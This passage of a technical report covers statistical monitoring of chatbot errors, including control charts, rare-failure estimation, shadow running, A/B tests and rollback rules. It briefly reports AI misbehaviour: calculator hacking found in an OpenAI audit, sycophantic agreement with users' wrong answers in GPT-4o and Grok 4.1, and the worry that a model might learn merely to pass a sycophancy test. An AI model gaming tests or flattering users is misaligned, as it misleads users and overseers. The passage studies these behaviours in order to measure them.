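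These limits would catch the rise to 7.3% in the first week, but they are much slower to catch small changes. If the true rate rose to 5.3%, the measured rate would exceed the upper limit in only about one week in 40, and meanwhile three extra answers in every thousand would contain an error.

A cumulative-sum chart finds such changes faster by adding up small excesses from week to week. If *xₜ* is the error rate in week *t*, the running total is

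*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ₋₁* + *xₜ* − target − allowance)

The developer keeps a running total of how far each measured error rate exceeds the target, after subtracting a small allowance so that trivial excesses don't add up. The total never falls below zero. The allowance is often half a standard error, and the developer investigates when the total passes a threshold, often five standard errors. In this example, the target is 5%, the allowance is 0.15 percentage points, and the threshold is 1.54 points.

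Suppose the weekly rates are 5.3%, 5.5%, 5.2%, 5.6%, 5.4% and 5.5%. None is close to 5.9%. The running total over the six weeks is 0.15, 0.50, 0.55, 1.00, 1.25 and 1.60, so the chart raises an alarm in the sixth week.

The average wait for an alarm depends on the size of the change. These figures are approximate and count only alarms for a rise:

| True error rate | Upper three-standard-error limit | Cumulative sum |
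|---|---|---|
| 5.0% (every alarm is false) | 740 weeks | 930 weeks |
| 5.3% | 41 weeks | 11 weeks |
| 5.5% | 11 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 6.0% | 1.7 weeks | 2.4 weeks |
| 7.3% | 1 week | 1 week |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes much faster and a jump to 6% slightly slower, so using both charts makes sense. Neither is well suited to detecting a brief fault. At 5,000 answers a week, the developer grades only about 30 an hour, so even the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault would have added two or three errors if half of the affected answers had been wrong.

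Faster detection means more false alarms. Lowering the cumulative sum's threshold from five standard errors to three would catch a rise to 5.3% after about 7 weeks instead of 11, but false alarms would come about every two years instead of every 18. Using more charts can increase false alarms even more. If a developer kept separate charts for 50 combinations of server, language and subject, and each chart gave a false alarm every 370 weeks, the developer would get a false alarm about every seven weeks.

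These figures all depend on the true rate staying at exactly 5% when nothing is wrong, but OpenAI's weekly results suggest that real rates vary. If shifts in users' questions moved the true rate up and down with a standard deviation of half a point, about one week in nine would fall outside the limits of 4.1% and 5.9%. In the three-type example, a standard deviation of only 1.3 points in the share of obscure questions would cause that much variation in the true rate. The developer can set wider limits based on the variation in past weeks, but small faults will then take longer to find. Reweighting each week's results to a standard mix of question types is better, because it removes much of the variation caused by users without hiding changes in the system.

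Before acting on an alarm, the developer can also grade a second sample of answers from the same week. If the true rate is still 5%, another 5,000 answers have only about a 2% chance of giving a rate above 5.6%, so a second high result is unlikely to be due to sampling error. The fixed question sets can then help show whether the system is at fault.

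## Finding rare failures

A control chart tracks an average, and some errors are too rare to move it. If a chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in one answer per million, a weekly sample of 5,000 answers will include one about once every four years. A popular chatbot's users will receive many such answers every day.

### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose a developer checks *n* randomly chosen answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of finding none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. A thousand answers without an error exclude only rates above 0.3%, and at that rate a product that gives 100 million answers a day would give 300,000 faulty ones. Excluding rates above one in a million takes 3 million answers without an error, and at that rate the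 product would still give 100 faulty answers a day.

Measuring the rate of a rare failure takes even more answers than bounding it. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that it takes about 10 million answers to estimate a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one-tenth of that rate.

Live traffic supplies enough answers to include rare failures, but someone has to grade them. If one answer in a million is wrong, a system that gives 100 million answers a day makes about 100 errors a day. A random 1% sample would be a million answers to grade. It would contain one error on average, and none on 37% of days.

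### OpenAI's detection threshold

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* calculates how rare a new kind of misbehaviour could be before an audit of GPT-5.4's live conversations might miss it. The calculation, made before the live results were examined, uses a sample of about 700,000 conversations. It assumes that the audit had to see a new type at least 10 times to be sure of noticing it, and that there would be at most 10 new types.

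OpenAI accepted a 5% chance of missing any type above the threshold. Divided among 10 types, that leaves 0.5% for each. If a type is expected to occur *λ* times in the sample, the probability that it occurs fewer than 10 times is approximately

*e*^(−*λ*) × (1 + *λ* + *λ*²/2! + … + *λ*⁹/9!)

This equals 0.5% when *λ* is 20. The threshold is therefore 20 ÷ 700,000 (0.00286%), or one conversation in 35,000. The audit found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic. But at 100 million answers a day, a failure just below the threshold would happen more than 2,800 times daily.

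The calculation assumes that the audit detects everything that occurs at least 10 times. The evidence for this is weak, because although OpenAI found that its audit would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, calculator hacking was fairly common. If a new type had to occur 100 times before the audit detected it, the threshold would rise to 0.018%, more than six times as high. The limit of 10 types matters much less, since allowing 100 types would raise the threshold only to 0.0034%. The audit also covered only misaligned behaviour, so an honest mistake about a dose wouldn't have counted.

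### When most alarms are false

A grader that wrongly flags 1% of correct answers would raise about 10,000 false alarms in that daily sample of a million, alongside the one real error. At a minute each, checking them would take a person about 170 hours. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the total wouldn't reveal the real error, because the actual number varies by about 100 from day to day by chance.

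For rare errors, the ratio of real alarms to false ones is roughly

(share of errors caught × true error rate) ÷ share of correct answers wrongly flagged

A grader is useful for finding rare errors only if its false-alarm rate is about as low as the error rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Pinterest, where a model labels content that breaks the site's rules. If 0.1% of views go to such content and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of other views, about half of its flags are false.

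Checkers for invented citations also raise mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of references are fabricated, about 24 of every 25 references GPT-5.1 flags are genuine. This implies that GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a genuine one. The best checker still raised four or five false alarms for each fabrication it caught.

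*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of automated grading in production at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The automated graders flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million checks. A second model gave a different verdict on 94% of the flags, which shows that the flags were unreliable, though not that they were wrong. On one day, an upgrade to the grading model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11%, with no real change in the answers.

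The company chose a grading model for each kind of failure, rewrote the instructions to cover only clear, serious failures, and required several runs to agree before many of the graders could raise a flag. After these changes, the number of flags on 2,482 invented test cases fell from 4,002 to 88, while the number of correct flags rose from 24 to 43.

Requiring a grader's runs to agree reduces false alarms but also makes it miss more errors. If the runs were independent, requiring three flags would cut a 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million and the share of errors caught from 80% to 51%. Both effects are smaller in practice because runs of the same model tend to repeat the same mistakes. To check that the stricter graders still worked, Rohlfs and colleagues tested them on 570 invented severe failures, and the graders caught all of them. This result is reassuring for blatant errors but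 provides little evidence about subtle ones. One grader was tested on only 12 of these cases, so its true catch rate could be as low as 73.5%.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Stress tests overcome the shortage of errors by using prompts likely to cause them. A tester might ask about medicines with similar names, or build a false assumption into the question. A developer can fix the resulting errors before release, but can't tell from the tests how often users would have encountered them. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) make this point about automated searches for bad behaviour in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) add in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice and miss others by looking in the wrong place.

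Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare behaviour by defining a fixed distribution of artificial prompts and searching it in stages, each concentrating on more extreme behaviour than the last. They multiply the stages' probabilities to get the probability of the most extreme behaviour. They needed as few as 200 model calls, but they measured overlong and repetitive answers, not false ones. They warn that the results don't estimate how often users would see the behaviour, because users don't write prompts like these.

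Searching for rare failures works well when they cluster. Kim and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of the errors made by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b involved the fraction 2/7. For instance, the model calculated that two-sevenths of 84 balls is 12 instead of 24.

Kim and colleagues used early failures to learn which versions of a problem a model was more likely to fail, tested those more often, and corrected for the extra testing. In the best case, this matched the precision of uniform sampling with 156 times fewer model calls, but in one of the weaker cases the reduction was less than fourfold. The method needs some failures to learn from, and the team left out combinations of problem and model that produced too few. A developer could try the same approach with a question about the maximum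 dose of a medicine, varying the medicine and the patient's age, if someone could supply all the correct answers.

### Oversampling risky topics

The same correction works on live traffic. Suppose medication questions make up 2% of traffic. The developer grades 2,000 answers to them and finds 30 errors, or 1.5%, then grades 2,000 answers from the rest of traffic and finds 4, or 0.2%. Weighting each rate by its share of traffic gives the overall rate:

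0.02 × 1.5% + 0.98 × 0.2% = 0.226%

A uniform sample of 4,000 answers would include about 80 on medication, with about one error among them. That is too few errors to show that medication answers are wrong more often than the rest.

The estimate of the overall error rate, however, is less precise than a uniform sample would have given, with a standard error of 0.098 percentage points instead of 0.075. Half of the grading went to medication questions, which account for only 13% of all errors. If the developer cared only about the overall rate, the best split would be about 210 medication answers and 3,790 others, which would barely improve on uniform sampling. Oversampling a topic makes the estimate for that topic much more precise, but it substantially improves the overall estimate only if most errors fall within the topic.

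Each error outside the topic counts 49 times as much as a medication error, so one more would raise the overall rate from 0.226% to 0.275%. Even if the 2,000 answers outside the topic had contained no errors, the 3/*n* rule would still have given an upper limit of 0.15% on the error rate in that 98% of traffic.

Pinterest has used a finer version of this method every day for over a year. Its system selects each item with a probability based on how many people viewed it and a risk score from the company's safety models, then divides the item's contribution to the estimate by that probability. A small constant in the formula ensures that any item can be selected, including those the safety models score as harmless. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but stays unbiased.

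Dobi and colleagues report an effective sample size alongside each result, to show how much the unequal weights reduce precision. In the medication example, the effective sample size would be about 2,080 for 4,000 graded answers. They also found that the measured rates correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, so the reports would have been a poor substitute for measurement.

A chatbot developer could use a probe's output as the risk score. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) suggests dividing the data into groups first and using the scores only within each group, which limits the damage if the scores are badly calibrated.

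### Rare answers to the same question

These methods all look for risky questions, but a model may answer the same question correctly thousands of times and then get it wrong. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, demonstrated this with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, it complied with 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it complied at least once with 74%.

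To avoid needing so many answers, the team altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often. If the normal model writes an answer *x* with probability *p*(*x*) and the altered one with probability *q*(*x*), then

estimated failure rate = average of [*p*(*x*) ÷ *q*(*x*) if *x* is a failure, otherwise 0]

where the average runs over the altered model's answers. If the altered model is 50 times as likely to write a particular bad answer, each occurrence counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. Estimates from 1,000 altered answers generally agreed with those from 10,000 normal ones, and the paper reports savings of 10 to 20 times overall.

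One test covered hallucination, using two small models and 20 harmless but leading prompts. The method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but its advantage was smaller than for sycophancy because hallucinations were more common on these prompts. The team chose prompts on which the models failed often enough to check the estimates, since the chance of a hallucination on a typical harmless prompt is negligible. It is therefore still unknown how well the method works for factual errors that are actually rare. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and a grading model's mistakes carry over into the estimate.

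Rewording a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in 7 million to one in 700. If factual questions behave similarly, a developer who tests one phrasing of a question about a medicine learns little about how the model will answer other phrasings.

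In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often random text would make a model produce a particular next word or word fragment. They used much simpler models, with one, two or four layers. The true probabilities, which they established with about 4.3 billion runs, ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs, so ordinary sampling would almost always have found nothing.

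The best methods searched for text that triggered the rare output, then reweighted the results to correct for the search. A second approach sampled the model's internal activity on ordinary text and extrapolated to extreme values. It did worse than the search methods but better than ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton note that the random text and single-word outputs they tested are far from realistic use.

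According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), searching for inputs that trigger the rarest outputs often finds none and so gives an estimate of zero, while extrapolating from internal activity tends to give estimates that are too high. A false zero is the more dangerous mistake for a safety decision.

Altering the model has a similar weakness, because weighting can only count failures that the altered model produces. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore makes a second estimate from the same answers by extrapolating the trend in the failure rate back to the normal model. In one example, 1,024 answers from an altered model included 124 failures, enough for both calculations. The trend estimate assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line, so a large gap between the two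 estimates is a warning that at least one may be wrong.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues tried to predict failures that hadn't appeared in testing. They estimated each prompt's probability *p* of producing a bad output, then converted it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). Among the riskiest prompts, the score should rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts tested. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

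For example, suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 fails with probability 0.001% and the riskiest in 1,000 with probability 0.01%. The negative logarithm of the probability then falls by a fifth, from 11.5 to 9.2. If it falls by another fifth with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, the riskiest prompt in 100,000 will fail with probability about 0.28%.

The main test used prompts asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The team used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared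 with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

In most of this test, a bad output meant one specific sentence, whose probability takes little compute to calculate. A factual error can take many forms, so a developer would have to generate and grade many answers to each prompt. A smaller experiment did this with 100 or 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any prompt would fail more than half the time.

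Jones and colleagues assumed that future prompts would resemble the tested ones, and they extrapolated over at most three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 100 million daily answers would require extrapolating over five. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the worst results on unseen prompts, but they randomly split reworded versions of the same 309 requests between the test set and the unseen prompts, so many of the unseen prompts probably closely resembled prompts in the test set.

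Such forecasts can fail when the difficulty of the questions changes. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) scored the severity of factual errors by 21 open models on a scale from 0 to 4, then used errors on easy questions to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predictions were too low for 17 models and within a factor of 1.5 for the other four. Errors of every severity were more common on the hard questions, an increase that couldn't be estimated from the easy ones.

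### Weighting errors by harm

A wrong date in a history answer usually does little harm, but a wrong dose can kill someone. Suppose 0.5% of answers contain a wrong date and 0.001% contain a dangerous dosage error, and the developer considers the dosage error 1,000 times as harmful. In 100,000 answers, the 500 wrong dates would count as 500 units of harm and the one dosage error as 1,000. The dosage error would barely affect an unweighted error rate.

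Severity weights also change which answers are worth grading. To estimate total harm as precisely as possible, the number of answers graded from each topic should be proportional to

share of traffic × harm per error × √(*e*(1 − *e*))

where *e* is the topic's error rate. In the earlier example, counting all errors equally meant grading about 210 medication answers out of 4,000. If a medication error counts 50 times as much as any other, the best number is about 2,940. Medication questions still account for only 13% of errors, but they now account for 88% of the harm.

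That 88% depends heavily on the chosen weight. With a weight of 5 instead of 50, it would be 43%. A developer can avoid imposing one set of weights on everybody by reporting each level of severity separately. For example, *RxScribe Bench* (2026), a test of models that read Indian prescriptions, separately counts invented medicines, invented clinical values and invented administrative details. It gives counts because a blended rate doesn't show whether it is based on few events or many.

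Severity is difficult to assign. Wang found that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B were both wrong on 58.6% of questions, but DeepSeek's errors became rarer more slowly as severity rose. When Wang merged the scale's nine levels into five, however, the ranking of models by this measure changed almost completely. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) looks for risky language in medical answers, such as instructions about treatment, without judging whether the answers are correct. Correct advice also contains such language, so this is a poor measure of error, but it could help a developer choose which answers to grade.

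Some severe errors are omissions, which a grader that checks only the claims in an answer would miss. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) tested models on medical consultations and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. In most of these errors, the model failed to recommend something the patient needed.

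## Comparing versions on live users and deciding what to release

Once a candidate version has passed its offline tests, a developer can try it on live traffic. In shadow running, the candidate answers users' messages, but users see only the current version's answers. In a staged rollout, some users receive the candidate's answers. A rollout is also a randomised A/B test if the developer chooses those users at random and compares them with everyone else over the same period.

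### Shadow running

Shadow running resembles deployment simulation, except that the candidate answers messages as they arrive. The candidate can therefore access the same web pages as the current version and run on the servers it would use after release. Because both versions answer the same messages, the developer gets a paired comparison, which an ordinary A/B test doesn't provide. *Developing a Reliable, Fast, General-Purpose Hallucination Detection and Mitigation Service* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a set-up at Microsoft, which sent copies of live traffic to several versions of a system for correcting hallucinations and used GPT-4 to grade the results.

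No user is at risk, but as in a replay, the developer can't see how users would have reacted to the candidate's answers. The developer also pays for two answers to each message and has to stop the candidate from sending emails or making bookings a second time.

### What random assignment controls

Software companies call a small first release a canary test. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) explain in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* how Netflix runs one as a controlled experiment. Netflix randomly assigns some users or traffic to the new release and some to a copy of the old one. News events, the seasons and upgrades to shared systems then affect both groups equally, so any difference too large to be due to chance must come from the release.

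Before-and-after monitoring lacks this protection against changes in traffic. Suppose a new version, as reliable as the old one, had launched just as obscure questions doubled their share of traffic in the earlier example. The new version would have looked worse in a before-and-after comparison because the error rate rose by 1.9 points. In an A/B test, both groups would have shown the rise.

Pooling results across days during a staged rollout can make one version look worse than another when they are equally good. Suppose two equally good versions share 10 million answers a day. On Monday, the new version handles 1% of traffic and both versions have an error rate of 5%. On Tuesday, it handles 50%, users ask harder questions, and both versions have an error rate of 7%. Over the two days, the new version's error rate is 7.0% and the old one's is 5.7%, because most of the new version's answers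 came on Tuesday. Comparing the versions within each day and then averaging the daily differences removes this false difference.

Developers must choose the first users of a new version at random. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, OpenAI planned an "alpha" phase for volunteers. Volunteers can find errors early, but they probably ask different questions from other users, so their error rate can't be fairly compared with everyone else's.

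Random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. If people trust the new version with harder questions, its error rate can rise even though it answers every question as well as the old version would. Shadow running gives both versions the same questions, so a rise that appears only in the A/B test is a sign that users have changed what they ask. A grader that treats the versions differently will also bias a randomised test.

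An average can hide a fault as well. Lindon and colleagues note that two releases can have the same average delay before a video starts, even though one has far more very long delays. Similarly, two chatbots might average the same number of wrong claims per answer, even though one makes most of its errors in a few answers.

*GUIDE* (2026), a paper about software that corrects misspelt Chinese search queries, describes a live test that measured errors directly. The new system handled 4.2% of a search service's traffic for ten days in September 2025, and people annotated random samples of live queries. The misspelling rate was 0.86% with the new system and 2.58% with the old one. The developers kept measuring monthly after the full rollout, and the reduction lasted. The precision of the misspelling rates depends on how many queries people annotated, not on the tens of millions of daily page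 views that the paper cites as grounds for confidence in the test. A thousand annotated queries from each group would have been enough to distinguish the two rates, since the difference would then be about three standard errors.

### Why users' approval is a poor measure of truth

Chatbot companies often judge A/B tests by ratings, preferences and usage, which cost much less to collect than fact-checked answers. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because users in its A/B test liked it, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

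In November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 after a two-week silent rollout to a growing share of traffic. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that the new model won 64.78% of blind side-by-side comparisons with its predecessor on live traffic. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) also reports a test in which users suggest a wrong answer, such as that sodium bicarbonate contains nitrogen. Grok 4 agreed with the wrong answer in 7% of cases, and the two versions of Grok 4.1 did so in 19% and 23%. This doesn't show that people preferred Grok 4.1 because it agreed with them. xAI also found that Grok 4.1 made fewer factual errors than an earlier fast model on a sample of real information-seeking queries. The preference result alone would not have revealed either change.

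*Benchmarking and Learning Real-World Customer Service Dialogue* (Gao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version of a ByteDance customer-service model that gained users' approval despite a high hallucination rate. It hallucinated in 43.9% of difficult test cases, compared with 23.7% for the model it was built from. In randomised live tests against the company's existing production model, the share of sessions that users marked as resolved rose by 11.8% in community support and 8.1% in livestream support. The paper doesn't give the production model's offline hallucination rate, so the early version may not have been less truthful than the model it was tested against.

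People who trust a chatbot are less likely to notice when it is wrong. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), participants with more trust in chatbots did better when the chatbot's answer was correct and worse when it was incorrect. A version that users trust more could therefore get better ratings while leaving more people misinformed.

Some companies measure engagement in live tests and errors in offline tests. *Melo* (2026) reports that a music recommendation agent increased playlist retention and listening time in a live A/B test, but the developers used only offline tests to measure how often it misidentified songs or artists. This approach is reasonable if the offline test resembles real use, but the live test does not confirm that it does.

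### The same property measured offline and live

The GPT-5 sycophancy results mentioned earlier are the clearest published case of a developer measuring the same property both offline and on live users. OpenAI's offline sycophancy score fell 64%, from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for gpt-5-main. In early A/B tests, sycophancy fell 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

The offline test predicted the direction of the change correctly and came close on its size. The live drop also makes it unlikely that the model had only learned to pass the test, which was a concern because OpenAI had used such scores in training. It is harder to judge how close the match was, because OpenAI published neither the live rates nor their margins of error. If 5% of 1,000 sampled GPT-4o answers had been sycophantic, a measured drop of 69% among 1,000 answers from the new model would have a 95% confidence interval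 from about 46% to 82%.

This is evidence about sycophancy, not factuality, because flattery and factual errors can each occur without the other.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three more pairs, for an October 2025 update to GPT-5. The offline figures below follow from the share of difficult conversations in which each version met OpenAI's standards:

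| Undesired responses about | Offline, before and after | Offline change | Live change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 73% and 8% | −89% | −65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% and 9% | −61% | −65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% and 3% | −94% | About −80% |

The offline and live results again moved in the same direction, but the offline test overstated the improvement in two of the three categories. OpenAI doesn't describe random assignment for the live figures, so changes in users' conversations may have contributed. Other new safeguards may also have contributed to the self-harm result.

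The closest published results on factual errors leave out at least one part of the comparison. Gao and colleagues' final model hallucinated in 19.7% of their difficult offline test cases. After its launch, people checked live dialogues every day and found a hallucination rate below 10%, but the paper gives no live rate for the previous model. The same checks found a rate below 0.05% for serious business risks, such as promising too much to a customer, compared with 8.7% offline. The offline rate was at least about twice the live rate for hallucinations, but more than 170 times the live rate for business risks.

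Microsoft tested its correction system offline and on live traffic, but with different graders. Offline, a person checked 25 passages that the system had flagged as unsupported by their source documents, agreed with 15 of the flags, and judged that the system had fixed 10 of those 15. On live traffic, GPT-4 agreed with more than 80% of the flags and judged more than half of the corrections successful. The higher agreement may be weak evidence of accuracy, because GPT-4 had also labelled the data used to train the detector. The offline share fixed is based on only 15 cases, so its 95% interval, roughly 42% to 85%, is too wide to show whether the correction rate differed between the two settings.

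Other companies have measured how often a single version hallucinates on live traffic. *K-FinHallu* (2026) estimates that 21.9% of answers from a Korean financial service contained hallucinations. Reviewers flagged 960 of 2,265 answers for errors of various kinds. They then examined 434 of the flagged answers closely and confirmed hallucinations in 224. The estimate assumes that the other flagged answers were similar and that the unflagged ones contained no hallucinations. The estimate gives a developer a useful starting point, but it doesn't show whether an offline test can predict the effect of an update.

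### Setting an offline gate

An offline gate blocks a candidate if its measured error rate exceeds the current version's by more than a threshold, *t*. It can make two kinds of mistake. A false block stops a candidate that is no worse than the current version, and a false pass admits one that is harmful. If the measured difference has a standard error *s*, and a harmful candidate is worse by *δ*, then:

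false-block rate = 1 − Φ(*t*/*s*)

false-pass rate = Φ((*t* − *δ*)/*s*)

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Suppose a harmful candidate has an error rate of 7% instead of 5%, and the two versions differ in correctness on 6% of prompts. With *n* shared prompts, *s* is about √(0.06/*n*), which gives these results:

| Shared prompts | Threshold | Equally good candidates blocked | Harmful candidates passed |
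|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 points | 50% | 3% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 18% | 18% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 5% | 43% |
| 2,000 | 0.9 points | 5% | 2% |

The third row shows the conventional rule, which blocks a candidate only if the regression is statistically significant at the 5% level. With 500 prompts, that rule would pass 43% of harmful candidates. It strictly limits false blocks, but its rate of false passes depends on the size of the test.

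The right threshold depends on the cost of each mistake. If a share *π* of candidates is harmful, a false block costs *B* and a false pass costs *P*, the average cost is lowest at

*t* = *δ*/2 + (*s*²/*δ*) × ln[(1 − *π*)*B* ÷ (*πP*)]

Suppose one candidate in five is harmful, and passing a harmful candidate is ten times as bad as blocking an equally good one. With 500 prompts, the best threshold is 0.45 points, which blocks 34% of equally good candidates and passes 8% of harmful ones. With 2,000 prompts, the best threshold is 0.86 points, and those rates fall to 6% and 2%. Adding prompts reduces both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other.

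*Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the business software company FlowX.AI, requires a new version to be significantly better than the current one on a fixed data set before it receives live traffic. The new version then gets a small share of that traffic, for instance 10%, and is rolled back automatically if its results get worse. The requirement to be better suits a repair meant to reduce errors, but it would block an update that made the product faster without changing its accuracy. The paper's invented example uses 50 test cases, which is enough to confirm a fall in hallucinations from 28% to 8%. For a product with a 5% error rate, however, 50 answers would contain only two or three errors.

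All these calculations assume that a difference between versions is the same size for users as on the test set. A developer can check this against past releases, but only for candidates that passed the gate, because blocked ones never reached users. Running a few blocked candidates in shadow mode would show how often the gate blocks candidates that should have been released.

### When a live test would do too much harm

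A live test can catch a false pass, but only after some users have received worse answers. When errors are rare and dangerous, the harm to those users can be too great to accept. Suppose a candidate doubles the rate of dangerous dosage errors from one to two in 100,000 answers. By the formula for comparing two versions, an 80% chance of detecting the increase requires about 2.4 million graded answers from each version. By then, the candidate would have given users about 47 dangerous answers, 24 more than the old version would have. Shadow running could collect the same evidence without showing users any of the candidate's answers.

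Ordinary errors also limit how small a difference between versions is worth testing for. Detecting a smaller difference requires grading more answers, and in a live test real people receive all of them, including any wrong ones. The developer can reduce this exposure by grading a larger share of the new version's answers instead of giving the version to more users.

### Why daily checks cause false alarms

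A developer running a live test will want to check the results every day, to stop a bad version early. But an ordinary significance test limits false alarms to 5% only if the developer uses it once. If the two versions are equally good and each day adds the same amount of data, testing daily until a result is significant gives a false alarm in about 19% of ten-day tests and 25% of 20-day tests. Lindon and colleagues found that Netflix developers tested repeatedly in this way.

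Sequential tests allow repeated checks. A group sequential test requires stronger evidence at each planned check than a single test would, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at the chosen level. With three equally spaced checks and the same limit at each, the limit rises from the usual 1.96 standard errors to about 2.29. According to *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023), the US Food and Drug Administration recommends planning such checks in advance in clinical trials, but fixed schedules are impractical for most online experiments.

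An anytime-valid test allows any number of checks at any time. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) introduced such tests for online experiments. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey in which nothing had any effect and tested the results after every ten respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary tests produced far too many false positives, while anytime-valid tests kept the false positive rate below 5%. Anytime-valid tests usually take longer to give an answer than tests with a few planned checks.

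*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a group sequential design developed at Meta, with daily checks from the fifth day. A team launches a feature early if the final result will very probably be good enough, and abandons it if success has become unlikely. Applied to about 2,000 experiments, the design cut the average length from 14 days to 8, although a test with no clear result could last 17. These experiments used a business metric and accepted a false-positive rate of 10%, so the time saved may be different in tests that measure factual errors.

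Their work also identifies three problems in designing a rollback rule. The same people return each day, so a second day of data adds less information than a day of new users would. If staff keep a test running after it has signalled failure, a bad version gets more chances to look successful. And a test that stops early tends to exaggerate the difference between versions, because it stops when the measured difference is unusually large.

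### A rollback rule worked through

Suppose a product gives 10 million answers a day, and the current version has an error rate of 5%. The new version gets 1% of traffic on the first day, 10% on the second and 50% on the third. Each day, the developer grades 2,000 answers from each version, taking one answer per user. The developer rolls back the new version if its error rate over all the answers graded so far exceeds the old version's by more than 2.29 standard errors. Grading the same number of answers from each version every day avoids the false difference that pooling results across days can create.

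If grading is perfect and results arrive at the end of each day, the rule performs roughly like this:

| New version's true error rate | Rollback after day 1 | After day 2 | After day 3 | No rollback | Average extra faulty answers in three days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 97.5% | 0 |
| 6% | 18% | 22% | 19% | 41% | 39,000 |
| 7% | 65% | 29% | 5% | 1% | 15,000 |
| 8% | 94% | 6% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 5,000 |

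The extra faulty answers are those the old version wouldn't have produced. The smallest regression in the table does the most damage, because the rule usually misses it while the new version has little traffic. It also has a 41% chance of passing all three checks, and after full release it would add 100,000 faulty answers a day.

At a true error rate of 7%, users receive 7,000 faulty answers on the first day, 2,000 more than the old version would have given them. If each user asks five questions and errors are independent, those answers reach about 6,100 of the 20,000 people in the group. The total rises to 77,000 if the rule triggers only after the second day, and to 427,000 if it triggers only after the third.

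Most of the harm therefore comes from widening the rollout too soon. If the developer kept the new version at 1% for all three days and did the same amount of grading, the average number of extra faulty answers would fall to between 2,400 and 3,200 for the three harmful versions. But if the new version is better, most users would have to wait longer for it.

The damage from a bad release also depends on how quickly it can be rolled back. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o. If a new version handled 50% of traffic with an error rate of 7%, one more day would mean another 350,000 faulty answers, 100,000 more than the old version would have given. A rollback that took just as long would allow far less damage if only 1% of users had the new version.

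The rise in errors measured at an early alarm can be an overestimate. If the true error rate were 6%, a real rise of one point, the developer would roll back after the first day only if the measured rise were at least about 1.6 points. The developer should therefore use fresh answers to estimate the real rise.

The rule also lets the rollout continue whenever there is no alarm, which favors the new version. If both versions had a measured error rate of 5% on the first day, the data would still be compatible with a rise of up to 1.1 percentage points (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). A cautious developer could require evidence that the rise is smaller than, for example, half a percentage point before moving to half of all traffic. Even if the measured rates were identical, that would take about 10,300 graded answers per version.

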